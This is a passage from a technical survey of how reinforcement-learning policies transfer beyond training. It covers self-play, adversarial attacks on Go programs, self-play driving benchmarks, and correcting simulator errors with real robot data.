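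The theorem shows only that this can happen. It makes no assumptions about which goals are easy for networks to learn, and in CoinRun the 2% of unusual levels were evidently enough to change what those agents learned. Still, the theorem suggests looking for distinguishing levels and training on them more often, which is the idea behind regret-based training.

All of these remedies require that a person or program can produce levels in which the two goals call for different behaviour, and that the reward is correct in those levels. The designers of the coin experiment knew what to vary because they had deliberately made the two goals coincide in training. For cases where no such level is available before deployment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to methods that let an agent detect an unfamiliar situation and ask an expert what to do. *CoinRun* describes another approach, an algorithm called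 ACE that keeps learning in the test levels without receiving rewards there. The paper reports that its agent then pursued the coin, but this is no longer zero-shot transfer, because the agent had practised in levels where the coin had moved.

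## Strategies fitted to particular opponents and partners

An agent's environment includes the other players, and the agent can come to depend on their habits as much as on the layout of a level. *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a simulated air-hockey agent that trained only against a fixed baseline program and beat it by an average of 14.5 to 0.1 over 20 matches. With the same table and rules, it then lost 0.7 to 14.3 to an agent with the same configuration that had trained against copies of itself (self-play).

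The formalism for mazes also covers games with another player. Let $J(\pi, \sigma)$ be the average return of policy $\pi$ when the other player uses policy $\sigma$. As long as $\sigma$ stays fixed, the other player's moves are part of the transition function. Changing $\sigma$ is therefore like changing the level, and an agent trained against only one opponent is like one trained in only one maze.

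### How self-play works

Self-play spares designers from having to program an opponent. In its simplest form it has four steps.

1. The designers create a policy that moves more or less at random and let copies of it control every player.
2. The copies play a large number of games against each other.
3. The training algorithm updates the policy from the wins and losses.
4. The improved policy takes over every player, and the cycle starts again.

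A beginner that faced an expert would lose every game and learn little from its rewards. In self-play, it wins about half its games from the start because its opponent is equally bad, and the opponent then improves at the same rate. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a curriculum that evolves automatically.

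However, self-play covers only the situations that the agent's copies create. If neither copy tries a plan, no training game contains the positions it leads to, and the agent's choices in those positions depend on how well its network extrapolates. The copies also share mistakes, so when one wrongly rates a position as safe, the other does too and is unlikely to steer the game there to exploit the error.

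Designers can widen the range of opponents an agent faces in training by keeping old versions of its policy as opponents. *A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge* (2024) describes an agent that played a random opponent from a pool in each episode. Every 1,000 episodes, a frozen copy of the agent was added to the pool, up to a total of 25. The designers first trained three agents with different styles of play in this way, then trained a new agent from scratch against a pool that already contained saved versions of all three. The new agent faced skilled and varied opponents from the start, although the variety was limited to styles the designers had thought of.

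Training a system against itself can produce strategies that work against many unfamiliar opponents. OpenAI Five, which controlled all five members of a team in the video game Dota 2, played most of its training games against its current self and the rest against earlier versions. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions, OG, 2–0. It then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 online games against the public. None of these human teams had taken part in its training, but OpenAI had restricted the choice of characters.

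### What an equilibrium strategy guarantees

There is a theoretical reason to expect good results in such contests. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Every finite game of this kind has a value $v$, which satisfies

$$\max_\pi \min_\sigma J(\pi, \sigma) = \min_\sigma \max_\pi J(\pi, \sigma) = v,$$

provided that players may randomise their moves. A policy that achieves the maximum on the left is an equilibrium strategy. It earns at least $v$ on average against every possible opponent, including one that knows the policy in full. In a symmetric game such as rock-paper-scissors, $v$ is 0, and the equilibrium strategy is to choose each move a third of the time.

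The exploitability of a policy is the amount by which it can fall short of this guarantee:

$$\text{Expl}(\pi) = v - \min_\sigma J(\pi, \sigma).$$

Suppose a player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always chooses paper wins half the rounds, draws a quarter and loses a quarter. With 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, the player loses 0.25 points per round on average, so the strategy's exploitability is 0.25.

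The guarantee sets only a minimum on winnings. Against someone who always chooses rock, the equilibrium strategy breaks even, while always choosing paper would win every round. But the guarantee is useful for transfer, because two equilibrium strategies from separate training runs can play each other without prior coordination and each still earns its guaranteed amount.

Self-play does not always find an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, if a policy favours rock, its copy learns to favour paper, the next version learns to favour scissors, and training can go round in circles. Training against the average of all earlier opponents, instead of only the latest, solves this in theory, which is one reason to keep a pool of old versions. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) notes that idealised forms of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium.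 Real training is not ideal, and nobody can calculate exploitability exactly in a game like Go, which has about $10^{172}$ possible states. Researchers can instead train an opponent to exploit the policy and see how much it wins.

### A class of position that Go programs misjudge

Go is a two-player zero-sum game, so self-play should offer more protection there than almost anywhere else. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo as their target because it was the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by self-play and chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Even without the search, its network is competitive with top professionals.

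Wang and colleagues trained an adversary solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned from its own moves and could query KataGo's network to predict the replies. It first played early, weaker versions of KataGo and moved on to later ones as it started to win. Its training used less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo when KataGo searched enough to play at a superhuman level, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Yet the adversary plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it. KataGo far outplays amateurs, so the three form a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors. Some researchers had argued that such cycles should become rarer among stronger players.

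The adversary wins by steering the game towards positions that KataGo misjudges, in which a large group of KataGo's stones forms a ring. Other superhuman Go programs share this weakness, and the adversary beat them without further training. Human experts also learned to exploit it, and consistently beat several programs without help from a computer.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways of defending Go AIs against opponents trained to exploit them, but newly trained adversaries overcame all three.

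- **Practice on the known positions.** From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its self-play games from examples of the misjudged positions. The resulting networks defended well against the original adversary, and one of them never lost to it. After some further training, the adversary's win rate rose from 0% to 92%. Another adversary beat a stronger network from May 2024 in 56% of games, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.
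- **Repeated attack and defence.** Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The final network usually beat every adversary it had practised against. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing that the network had used, beat it in 81% of games at a moderate level of search.
- **A different kind of network.** KataGo's network is convolutional, which means that it builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring patches. The researchers trained a professional-level program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It had the same weakness.

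Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring. The variations differ only slightly to a person and are about equally easy to defend against, but what KataGo had learned about one did not carry over well to the next. Since the type of network was not the cause, Tseng and colleagues suggest self-play as a likely one, though they did not test this directly. An agent whose only opponent has the same strength and way of reasoning may stop exploring too early and settle on a faulty method of judging whether a group is safe.

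These experiments measure the worst case. KataGo still beats people who don't know about the weakness, and the adversary needed unlimited practice against a frozen copy to find it. The defences helped somewhat, since new adversaries had a harder time when KataGo searched more. But the equilibrium guarantee is also about the worst case, and a program that loses nearly every game to a weak player is far from equilibrium.

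### Partners, mixed motives and more than two players

In many settings no such guarantee exists, however well the training works. An equilibrium among three or more players means only that nobody gains by changing strategy alone. A player who follows it can still lose if others change their strategies, even in a zero-sum game. Suppose three people each show heads or tails, and anyone who is alone in their choice pays 1 to each of the other two. If all three choose at random, they break even on average, and none of them can do better by changing alone. But if two of them start showing heads every time and the third keeps choosing at random, the third is alone in half of the rounds and loses 1 per round on average.

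With partners, the difficulty is that several conventions may be equally good. Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road without markings, and each driver swerves to its own left or its own right. If both choose the same side, they pass safely and earn 1 each; otherwise they collide and earn 0. Now suppose an agent trains with a copy of itself that chooses left with probability $p$. Choosing left earns the agent $p$ on average, and choosing right earns $1-p$. If $p$ drifts slightly above one half, left becomes the better choice, and training raises $p$ further until the agent always goes left. A drift below one half likewise leads the agent to always go right.

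Both outcomes give a perfect score in self-play. By symmetry, half of all training runs should end in each, so two drivers from separate runs will clash with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

If driving involved ten independent conventions of this kind, separately trained pairs would agree on all ten about once in a thousand times. More training does not help, because each driver already responds in the best way to the partner it knows. A driver that chooses at random scores one half on average with any partner, and no other strategy can guarantee a higher score with every partner.

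In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Micah Carroll and colleagues tested agents with human partners in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen and earn a joint score for the soup they deliver. Agents trained by self-play scored well with copies of themselves and much worse with people. Agents trained alongside a model fitted to recordings of human play generally did better with people. Carroll and colleagues argue that an opponent's mistake in a competitive game can only help a player who follows an equilibrium strategy, but a partner's mistake hurts both players, and a self-play agent has learned to rely on a partner that acts exactly as it would.

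Driving has elements of both kinds of game. Drivers want to arrive quickly and may compete for a gap, but they also need to follow the same conventions, so Cornelisse and colleagues call it a mixed-motive game. They note that an agent rewarded only for reaching its destination safely might learn to drive in reverse, sideways or on the wrong side of the road, because copies of it would have adapted to that behaviour.

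### Learning to drive from copies

Despite these problems, self-play has transferred unusually well in driving, at least between simulators. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) trained a single policy to control all the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians in the Gigaflow simulator. According to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026), training covered 1.6 billion kilometres in ten days. Gigaflow can run this fast because it represents the world as positions, boxes and lines and does not render camera images.

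The researchers varied the traffic lights, the shapes of a small family of artificial maps, and how strongly each vehicle could steer and accelerate. They also varied what the agents wanted. In each episode, agent $i$ received its own set of weights $c_i^j$ for the different parts of the reward, such as avoiding collisions or staying in lane, so its total reward was

$$R_i = \sum_j c_i^j R^j.$$

The policy received these weights as an input, so one network could drive cautiously or aggressively. Each copy therefore encountered others that behaved differently. To use the policy, engineers fix the weights at values that produce the driving style they want.

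A later system shows how much such weights can change behaviour. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) followed Gigaflow's approach and gave each agent a random collision weight $C$ between 0 and 1. Hitting another vehicle at $v$ metres per second reduces an agent's reward by $C(1 + 0.1v)$, and reaching a waypoint adds 0.25. In a collision at 10 metres per second, an agent with $C = 0.9$ loses 1.8, but one with $C = 0.1$ loses only 0.2, less than it gains from one waypoint. The policy therefore had to learn to drive among copies of itself, some of which had little incentive to avoid collisions.

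The Gigaflow policy outperformed earlier methods on benchmarks in CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, though none of these tests took place on a real road. CARLA is a separate simulator with its own programmed traffic, while nuPlan and Waymax build their scenes from recordings of real traffic. Sisask and colleagues give the policy's CARLA scores as 93, 99 and 92 out of 100 on three sets of routes. They also cite its best-known result, more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents in which a vehicle crashed or left the road. That figure comes from self-play, so it describes how the policy drives among copies of itself.

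The policy used no human driving data, but its reward relied on human knowledge of driving. Cornelisse and colleagues count nine reward terms that the designers had to tune individually. The simulated traffic also had limited variety. *SHRED* (2026) points out that cars, cyclists and pedestrians all moved according to the same steered-vehicle model, and that most of the differences in their behaviour came from the reward weights.

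Policies can also learn some conventions from maps. Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) report in *TerraZero* that their self-play policies learned to drive on the left in places with left-hand traffic, without demonstrations. Their simulator penalises driving against the direction of a lane, so unlike the two cars on the unmarked road, these agents did not have to choose a side arbitrarily. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) uses this to adapt a policy to a new city through self-play on that city's map. Conventions that no map records, such as how long to wait before taking a gap, are harder to learn this way.

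### Tests with unfamiliar traffic

Distelzweig and colleagues tested whether driving policies trained by self-play had learned to deal with traffic in general or only with policies like themselves. They took starting positions from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded real traffic, and had one policy control a single car in a simulator. In one version of the test, the other cars replayed the recorded movements of human drivers. In others, they followed a different learned policy or the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and its distance to the car in front.

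The researchers used PPO with fixed reward weights to train policies for up to 100 billion steps. A policy with a simple reward caused almost no collisions among copies of itself at any stage of training. It caused about ten times as many among IDM cars, and that rate did not steadily improve with more training. Adding reward terms for comfort and lane-keeping made the difference larger. Collisions were most frequent among replayed human drivers.

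Their benchmark score combines safety, reaching the goal and driving quality. The table shows this score for the 1,000 scenes with the most interaction between vehicles.

| Policy in the test car | IDM traffic | Self-play traffic | Imitation-trained traffic | Replayed human traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 15.1 | 20.5 | 15.7 | 12.1 |
| PDM, a rule-based planner | 24.0 | 29.1 | 30.4 | 20.6 |
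| SMART, trained by imitation | 27.7 | 33.3 | 36.2 | 37.7 |
| Self-play with PPO | 46.7 | 59.5 | 48.5 | 38.8 |

Self-play traffic seems to be easier for all four policies. The other three each scored 5 or 6 points more in it than in IDM traffic. The self-play policy scored 13 points more, so perhaps 7 of those points reflect familiarity with its own behaviour. It had the highest score in every kind of traffic, although its lead over SMART nearly disappeared among replayed human drivers. In 1,000 randomly chosen scenes, which were mostly routine, the rule-based planner did better than the self-play policy. The self-play policy lost much of its advantage among unfamiliar drivers, and tests among its own copies had hidden this loss, but the results don't show that self-play fails in unfamiliar traffic.

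Varying the reward weights helps, and Distelzweig and colleagues credit Gigaflow's robustness to it, but the drivers are still copies of one policy. *CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) started with a policy that had trained for 100 billion steps with varied weights and averaged 58.5 over eight kinds of traffic in the same interactive scenes. Another billion steps of self-play raised this to only 58.7, and replacing some of the other drivers with older versions of the policy had the same effect. A small gain is unsurprising from a billion steps, which is just 1% of the original training, but Wei and colleagues used the same amount of simulation in a different way and reached 66.6.

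Their method starts from failures, most of which occurred because the car waited too long and ran out of time. The program returns to a saved moment some way before the failure and retries the task in five driving styles, from cautious to aggressive. It keeps a retry only if the car reaches its goal, no other vehicle crashes or leaves the road as a result, and the retry succeeds again with different random choices. The training algorithm then teaches the policy to drive as it did in the kept retries when it is set to its normal style. The new policy completed 46% of the tasks in which the original had run out of time, compared with 5% after further ordinary self-play.

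The largest gains came in traffic unlike the policy's own, including replayed human drivers, but unfamiliarity was probably not the only problem. The original policy scored about 49 both among IDM cars and among cautious copies of itself, so slow traffic seems to be difficult for it whether or not the other cars are familiar. Setting the original policy to its aggressive style, with no further training, raised its score to 69.9, but it then caused collisions in 4.4% of tasks, compared with 2.6% for the new policy in its normal style. All of these tests were in simulation.

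### Rules that copies do not need

Sisask and colleagues wanted to prepare a policy for a real car in Tartu, Estonia. They trained on a detailed map of the city with 436 kilometres of lanes, and tested the result in CARLA and Waymax before any use on the road. On the three sets of CARLA routes, the model that drove better, a transformer, scored 29, 17 and 23, far below Gigaflow. Their analysis of the failures is more useful than this comparison, which is weak evidence about Gigaflow's method because they used a network a tenth of the size, a single graphics processor and different maps.

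Collisions with other vehicles were about as rare as Gigaflow's, with 15 in total. The low scores came mostly from breaking traffic rules and making route errors. The policy often drove through stop signs, and the researchers watched 117 cases. In 62%, there was no other vehicle at the junction that the policy had to deal with. In 24%, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. The designers had not rewarded stopping at signs, since most lines at junctions in Tartu only require drivers to give way. The policy also rarely needed to stop at an empty junction when driving among copies of itself.

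Other failures were more like the clash between the two cars on the narrow road. Sometimes the policy's car pulled out to pass another car while a third was approaching. It and the approaching car braked in time, but neither then resolved the standoff, and the policy's car stayed blocked until the test ended. Two of the collisions happened because the policy did not give way at a four-way stop.

Some violations did not involve other drivers. In 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers inspected, the policy had avoided the penalty by driving around the stop line in the oncoming lane. Most of the others arose because CARLA applies a different rule to cars already past the line when the light changes. A low score in another simulator can therefore reflect several other differences as well as unfamiliar partners, and researchers can separate these causes only by inspecting individual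 cases.

### Half an hour of human driving

If copies can settle on conventions that people don't share, an obvious remedy is to show them a few examples of human driving. Cornelisse and colleagues first fitted a small policy $h$ to recordings of human drivers, simply by imitation. They then trained a second policy by self-play with a bare reward: 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for crashing or leaving the road. To the usual quantity that training minimises, they added a penalty for departing from $h$:

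$$\lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{o}\left[\sum_a h(a|o) \log \frac{h(a|o)}{\pi(a|o)}\right].$$

Here $o$ is what the agent observes, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum is large when the policy almost never does something that people often do. If people keep right 90% of the time in some situation, a policy that keeps right 99% of the time has a penalty of about $0.14\lambda$, and one that keeps left 99% of the time has a penalty of about $3.8\lambda$. The two policies would earn the same reward among copies of themselves, so even a weak penalty can determine which one training produces, which may be why so little human data was enough.

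The researchers tested the policies in 10,000 new simulated scenes where the surrounding traffic replayed recorded human movements, so the other drivers could not react to the test car.

| Result among replayed human traffic | No human data | 30 minutes | 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused a collision | 2.1% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Left the road | 0.6% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| Reached the goal without any collision or leaving the road | 96.7% | 96.8% | 97.3% |

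With half an hour of human driving data, the self-play policy caused two thirds fewer collisions. For comparison, a policy trained by imitation on 52 days of recordings caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes. But the self-play policy also left the road more often, so its overall success rate hardly changed. The human data may still be worthwhile if collisions with people are more serious than leaving the road.

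Wei and colleagues adapted this method to their own policy and applied it after the main training. It raised the average score in randomly chosen scenes from 66.8 to 69.9 but barely changed it in the most interactive scenes, so examples of ordinary driving may be most useful in ordinary traffic. *SPACeR* (2025), which uses a large model of human traffic instead of a small imitation policy, describes divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play drivers on real roads.

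### From exact positions to cameras

A policy trained on exact positions also needs a way to work from camera images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) and *TerraTransfer* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) both trained a policy by self-play and then used it to teach a second policy that takes images as input. Both tested the second policy in HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator built from recordings of real streets, where it matched or slightly exceeded systems that had learned from human driving. These tests show that driving skill learned through self-play can carry over from exact positions to camera images, but because HUGSIM is a simulator, they don't show that it carries over to real roads.

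Some popular benchmarks do not test whether a policy can cope with human drivers. Wu and colleagues at Applied Intuition, a driving-software company, added rule-based road users such as jaywalkers and crashed cars to their self-play traffic. They report that their policy was the first fully learned one to get the top score on two standard tests, nuPlan's Val14 and InterPlan. The surrounding cars in both tests follow IDM. Distelzweig and colleagues also found that simple lane-following with a check for collisions gets close to a perfect score on Val14.

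*DriveZero* (2026), from the electric-car maker Xiaomi, reports a similar result. Letting copies of the policy control some of the background cars helped little on nuPlan, which the paper attributes to the benchmark's IDM traffic. Xiaomi still uses self-play in the version intended for real-world deployment, because rule-based and replayed cars do not respond to the test car as real drivers would.

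## What simulators leave out and how real data correct them

Simulated machines, like simulated drivers, don't respond exactly as real ones do, because a simulator replaces physical processes with equations that a computer can solve quickly. Engineers can't remove all the resulting errors, but they can record how the real machine behaves and use the recordings to correct the simulator or the policy.

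### The reality gap and the performance gap

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate the errors in a simulator from their effect on a policy's score. The reality gap is the difference between a simulator and the real system it stands for. Its main parts concern dynamics and perception:

$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \mathcal{M}_r}\left[D\left(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s,a) \,\|\, T_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\right)\right],$$

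$$G_{\text{perc}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim S_r}\left[D\left(O_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, O_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s)\right)\right].$$

Here $T$ gives the probability of each next state and $O$ the probability of each observation. $D$ is some measure of how much two distributions differ, and both averages run over situations that occur in the real system $\mathcal{M}_r$. The performance gap is the difference between one policy's score in simulation and its score in reality:

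$$G_{\text{perf}}(\pi) = \left|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\right|.$$

The performance gap can be small even when the reality gap is large, if the policy's success does not depend on what the simulator gets wrong. Suppose the road's friction coefficient $\mu$ is 0.9 in a simulator and 0.7 in reality. A car travelling at speed $v$ that brakes as hard as its tyres allow needs a distance of $v^2/(2\mu g)$ to stop, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. At 20 metres per second, this is 22.7 metres in the simulator and 29.1 metres on the real road. A policy that starts braking 22.7 metres before a line therefore stops at the line in the simulator but more than 6 metres past it in reality. A policy that starts braking 100 metres before the line needs a deceleration of only 2 metres per second squared, which either road can provide, so it stops at the line in both.

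Aljalbout and colleagues therefore consider an exact copy of reality neither achievable nor necessary. They cite experiments in which a model that was most accurate in high-scoring situations led to better control than one that was equally accurate everywhere. They also write the objective of transfer as minimising $G_{\text{perf}}$, but this can't be the whole objective because the gap, like the generalisation gap, is also 0 for a policy that does equally badly in the simulator and the real world.

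### Where simulators go wrong

The reality gap has many separate causes. The table lists eight that Aljalbout and colleagues discuss, with an example of how each can affect a robot.

| Source | Common simplification | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Contact and friction | Objects touch at a few points, and friction follows a simple formula | A cup slips out of the gripper |
| Flexible bodies | Robot arms and objects are perfectly rigid | The arm bends under a load and its gripper misses |
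| Batteries | Full power is always available | A drone has too little thrust to pull out of a dive |
| Delays | Motors respond instantly | The robot corrects too late, overshoots and starts to shake |
| Sensors | Each reading has its own independent random error | A position estimate drifts steadily to one side |
| Numerical integration | Time advances in small jumps | Small errors add up over a long task |
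| Wear and heat | Parts never change | A joint loosens and the robot becomes less precise |
| Human behaviour | People follow a script | The robot drives at people because simulated ones always stepped aside |

Batteries are easy to overlook. A motor's torque depends on the battery's voltage, which falls when the motors draw a lot of power and varies with the battery's temperature and age. A policy that runs the motors near their limits may command more acceleration than the real battery can support.

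Numerical integration causes errors even when the physical laws and measurements are perfect. A ball that falls from rest for one second drops 4.905 metres. A basic simulator that advances in steps of 10 milliseconds, using the speed at the start of each step, gives 4.856 metres, about 5 centimetres too little. Steps of 1 millisecond reduce the error to 5 millimetres but require ten times as many calculations.

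Other differences come from software. Commercial motors often contain filters and current limits that the manufacturer doesn't disclose, and laboratories add safety mechanisms, such as virtual walls, only to the real robot. A policy trained without virtual walls may keep pushing against one.

### How training exploits a simulator's errors

A simulator's errors help some policies and harm others, and training favours the ones they help. Write the simulated score as

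$$J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) = J_{\text{real}}(\pi) + e(\pi),$$

where $e(\pi)$ is the error in the score of policy $\pi$. An algorithm that maximises the left-hand side can succeed by finding a policy that is good in reality or one with a large positive error, and its rewards don't distinguish between the two.

Suppose 100 policies would each score 50 on a real robot, and the simulator adds to each score a random error with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. The highest simulated score will be about 62.5 on average, but the policy with that score will still score 50 on the robot. It ranked first because it had the largest positive error, so its simulated score is too high even though the simulator is right on average.

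Reinforcement learning can increase the error step by step, rather than only choosing from a fixed list. In the braking example, braking slightly later gets the car to the line sooner, which earns slightly more discounted reward. Training therefore moves the braking point closer to the line until the policy needs all of the friction in the simulator. Errors in contact can also be exploited. If a simulator pushes overlapping objects apart with too much force, a walking robot might learn to press its foot into the floor so that the excess force throws it forwards. A policy can learn to exploit these errors without representing that the physics is wrong.

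In competitive games, an opponent can also exploit these errors. Conti et al. (2026) make this point about robot table tennis, where a robot that misjudges a particular spin gives its opponent a way to win points. This resembles the weakness in KataGo, except that the robot's mistake comes from physics the simulator leaves out.

### What feedback can and cannot correct

How much an error matters depends on how fast it grows and how soon the policy can respond. Suppose the predicted position of an object is wrong by 1 millimetre and the error doubles every 0.1 seconds. After one second it has doubled ten times, to 1,024 millimetres, just over a metre. Measuring the starting position twice as accurately would delay this by only 0.1 seconds.

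Frequent correction helps much more, as it does with the double pendulum. If a policy observes the object every 20 milliseconds and corrects the error each time, the error grows by only about 15% (a factor of $2^{0.2}$) between corrections. The policy still cannot reduce the error below the precision of its sensors.

Delay makes a controller act on an outdated position. A vehicle that travels at 20 metres per second and takes 40 milliseconds to turn an image into a command moves 0.8 metres in that time. If the delay is constant and the simulator includes it, a policy can learn to compensate by predicting where the vehicle will be. A prediction that assumes constant velocity will be wrong by $\tfrac{1}{2}a\tau^2$, where $a$ is the acceleration and $\tau$ is the delay. For an acceleration of 40 metres per second squared, about four times that of gravity, this error is only 3 centimetres. But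 if the delay varies unpredictably by 10 milliseconds in either direction, the error can reach 20 centimetres, and prediction cannot remove it.

Feedback cannot correct every error. A drone whose motors are already at full power cannot add thrust to stop a fall. If a camera points 2 degrees to one side of where the controller assumes, a gate 10 metres away appears about 35 centimetres from its true position, and the controller steers towards the wrong place. Feedback also comes too late after an irreversible event, such as dropping a glass.

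### Measuring the simulator's parameters

The simplest repair is to measure quantities that the simulator already contains, such as masses, friction and delays. Engineers call this system identification. They record a real machine's actions and the states that followed, replay the same actions in the simulator, and look for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the difference:

$$\mathcal{E}(\theta) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left\|s_t^{\text{sim}}(\theta) - s_t^{\text{real}}\right\|^2.$$

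One skid on the real road may be enough to estimate the friction acting on the braking car. A stopping distance of 29.1 metres from 20 metres per second implies a friction coefficient of 0.7. If errors in a system grow quickly, engineers need to replay short stretches of a recording in the simulator, since even a nearly perfect simulator will diverge from a long recording.

A simulator can fit recorded data well and still have the wrong parameters. Pushing a box across a floor at constant speed takes a force of $\mu m g$, where $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction, $m$ is the mass of the box and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. A force of 10 newtons fits a 2-kilogram box with a friction coefficient of 0.51 just as well as a 4-kilogram box with a coefficient of 0.25. Simulators with either pair of values will predict such pushes correctly, but at least one will be badly wrong about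 the force needed to lift the box. Measuring that force in a single real lift would reveal the mass, which more recordings of pushing can't do.

System identification also cannot supply physics that the simulator lacks. No friction coefficient turns a rigid rope into a flexible one.

### Fitting a model of the remaining error

When adjusting parameters is not enough, engineers can fit a second model to the errors that remain, which are called residuals. Let $f(s,a)$ be the original model's prediction of the next state and $s'$ the state that actually followed. The residual model $g_\phi$, often a neural network with weights $\phi$, minimises

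$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')}\left\|g_\phi(s,a) - \left(s' - f(s,a)\right)\right\|^2,$$

and the corrected prediction is $f(s,a) + g_\phi(s,a)$. The second model has less to learn than a model of the whole machine would, because the original equations already account for most of the motion.

*RACER* (2026), which uses this loss for a racing robot with four legs and wheels, explains why adding a few real recordings to a large simulated set can leave predictions wrong. Suppose that in some state the robot slides 0 centimetres in the simulator and 10 centimetres in reality. A network that gives both sources equal weight will predict 5 centimetres, which is wrong for both. If 99% of the examples are simulated and all count equally, it will predict 0.1 centimetres. *RACER* instead trains the network on simulated data first, then freezes its weights and uses real data to learn a low-rank correction,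 which has few adjustable numbers. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, a rank-4 correction has $4 \times (256 + 256) = 2{,}048$ adjustable numbers, compared with 65,536 weights in the layer. A small set of real recordings can therefore change the predictions without overwriting everything the network learned from simulation.

A residual model can also correct the simulator's inputs. *QuadVerse* (2026) does this for a walking robot, using about 10 minutes of real walking data. The program replays the recorded actions in the simulator, and a network trained by reinforcement learning adds a small adjustment to each one so that the simulated robot follows the real robot's path. When a new policy later trains in the simulator, the program applies the same kind of adjustment but limits its size. *QuadVerse* calibrates the contact with the ground before fitting this network, because the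 network might otherwise compensate for the terrain instead of correcting the motors.

*World Translation* (2026) points out that both methods assume a robot's recent history contains enough information to determine the correction. This is often true. A robot can tell from its last few steps that a floor is slippery, but it can't tell from them that there is a patch of ice ahead that looks like the rest of the floor. A residual model is also reliable only near the situations in its data, so a correction fitted to slow walking may be wrong for running.

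### Rebuilding real scenes

Real-to-sim methods build the simulated scene from recordings. They use photographs or video to reconstruct the shapes of objects, how they look from different angles, and how parts such as drawers and hinges move. They then need to estimate mass, friction and stiffness, which can be inferred only indirectly from images. Aljalbout and colleagues report that methods for inferring moving parts from video still leave a considerable gap.

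*SimFoundry* (2026) builds such scenes automatically, then generates variants of the objects, scenes and tasks. When the trained policies controlled real robots without further training, the object variants improved average success rates by 17%, the scene variants by 21% and the task variants by 40%. For one policy, NVIDIA's project site gives a success rate of 100% in simulation and 96% in reality.

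World Labs' *Real-to-sim-to-real (R2S2R) as a scalable engine for training and evaluating robot policies* (2026) claims that policies trained on the company's reconstructed scenes, with no real-world training data, controlled several kinds of real robot. According to the company, robots plugged in cables, routed a power cord around a refrigerator and moved test tubes, each for an hour without human intervention. World Labs does not give success rates or the number of attempts behind each hour-long run, so its account can't establish how reliable the policies are. Real data still influence the policies through the simulator, because the company builds each simulation from recordings of the real robot, objects and surroundings, and from demonstrations of the task.

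Commercial video games offer detailed, ready-made worlds, but nobody has fitted those worlds to a particular robot. The start-up Melty lets researchers place robot models in existing games, and its demonstration showed humanoid robots trying to open car doors and drive in *Grand Theft Auto V*. The Indian news outlet Aaj Tak reports that Melty has released no results on how well skills learned in these games transfer to real robots.

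### Training on simulated and real data together

Engineers can also leave the simulator as it is and train the policy on both kinds of data, which is called co-training. *HyperSim* (2026) writes the quantity to minimise as

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{real}}.$$

Each $\mathcal{L}$ on the right measures how far the policy's actions are from those in a set of demonstrations, and $\alpha$ is the probability of drawing a simulated example. With $\alpha = 1$, training uses no real data. Usually $\alpha$ is slightly below 1, since there are far more simulated examples than real ones. With 10,000 simulated demonstrations, 100 real ones and $\alpha = 0.9$, training uses each real demonstration about 11 times as often as each simulated one.

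*Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (2025) tested training on simulated and real data together, using a robot arm and a humanoid robot. Adding simulated data improved performance on real tasks by an average of 38%, even though the simulated scenes differed noticeably from the real ones.

This is compatible with *RACER*'s warning about mixed data because the two methods learn different things. *RACER*'s network predicts what happens next, and simulated and real data can show conflicting outcomes for the same state. A co-trained policy predicts what to do, and reaching for a mug's handle may be the right action in both worlds even if the mug slides differently. The policy can also tell the sources apart when their images look different. Co-training should help less when the right action depends on physics that the simulator gets wrong. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a method for such cases that penalises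 learning from simulated examples whose dynamics differ greatly from the real ones.

### The Swift racing drone

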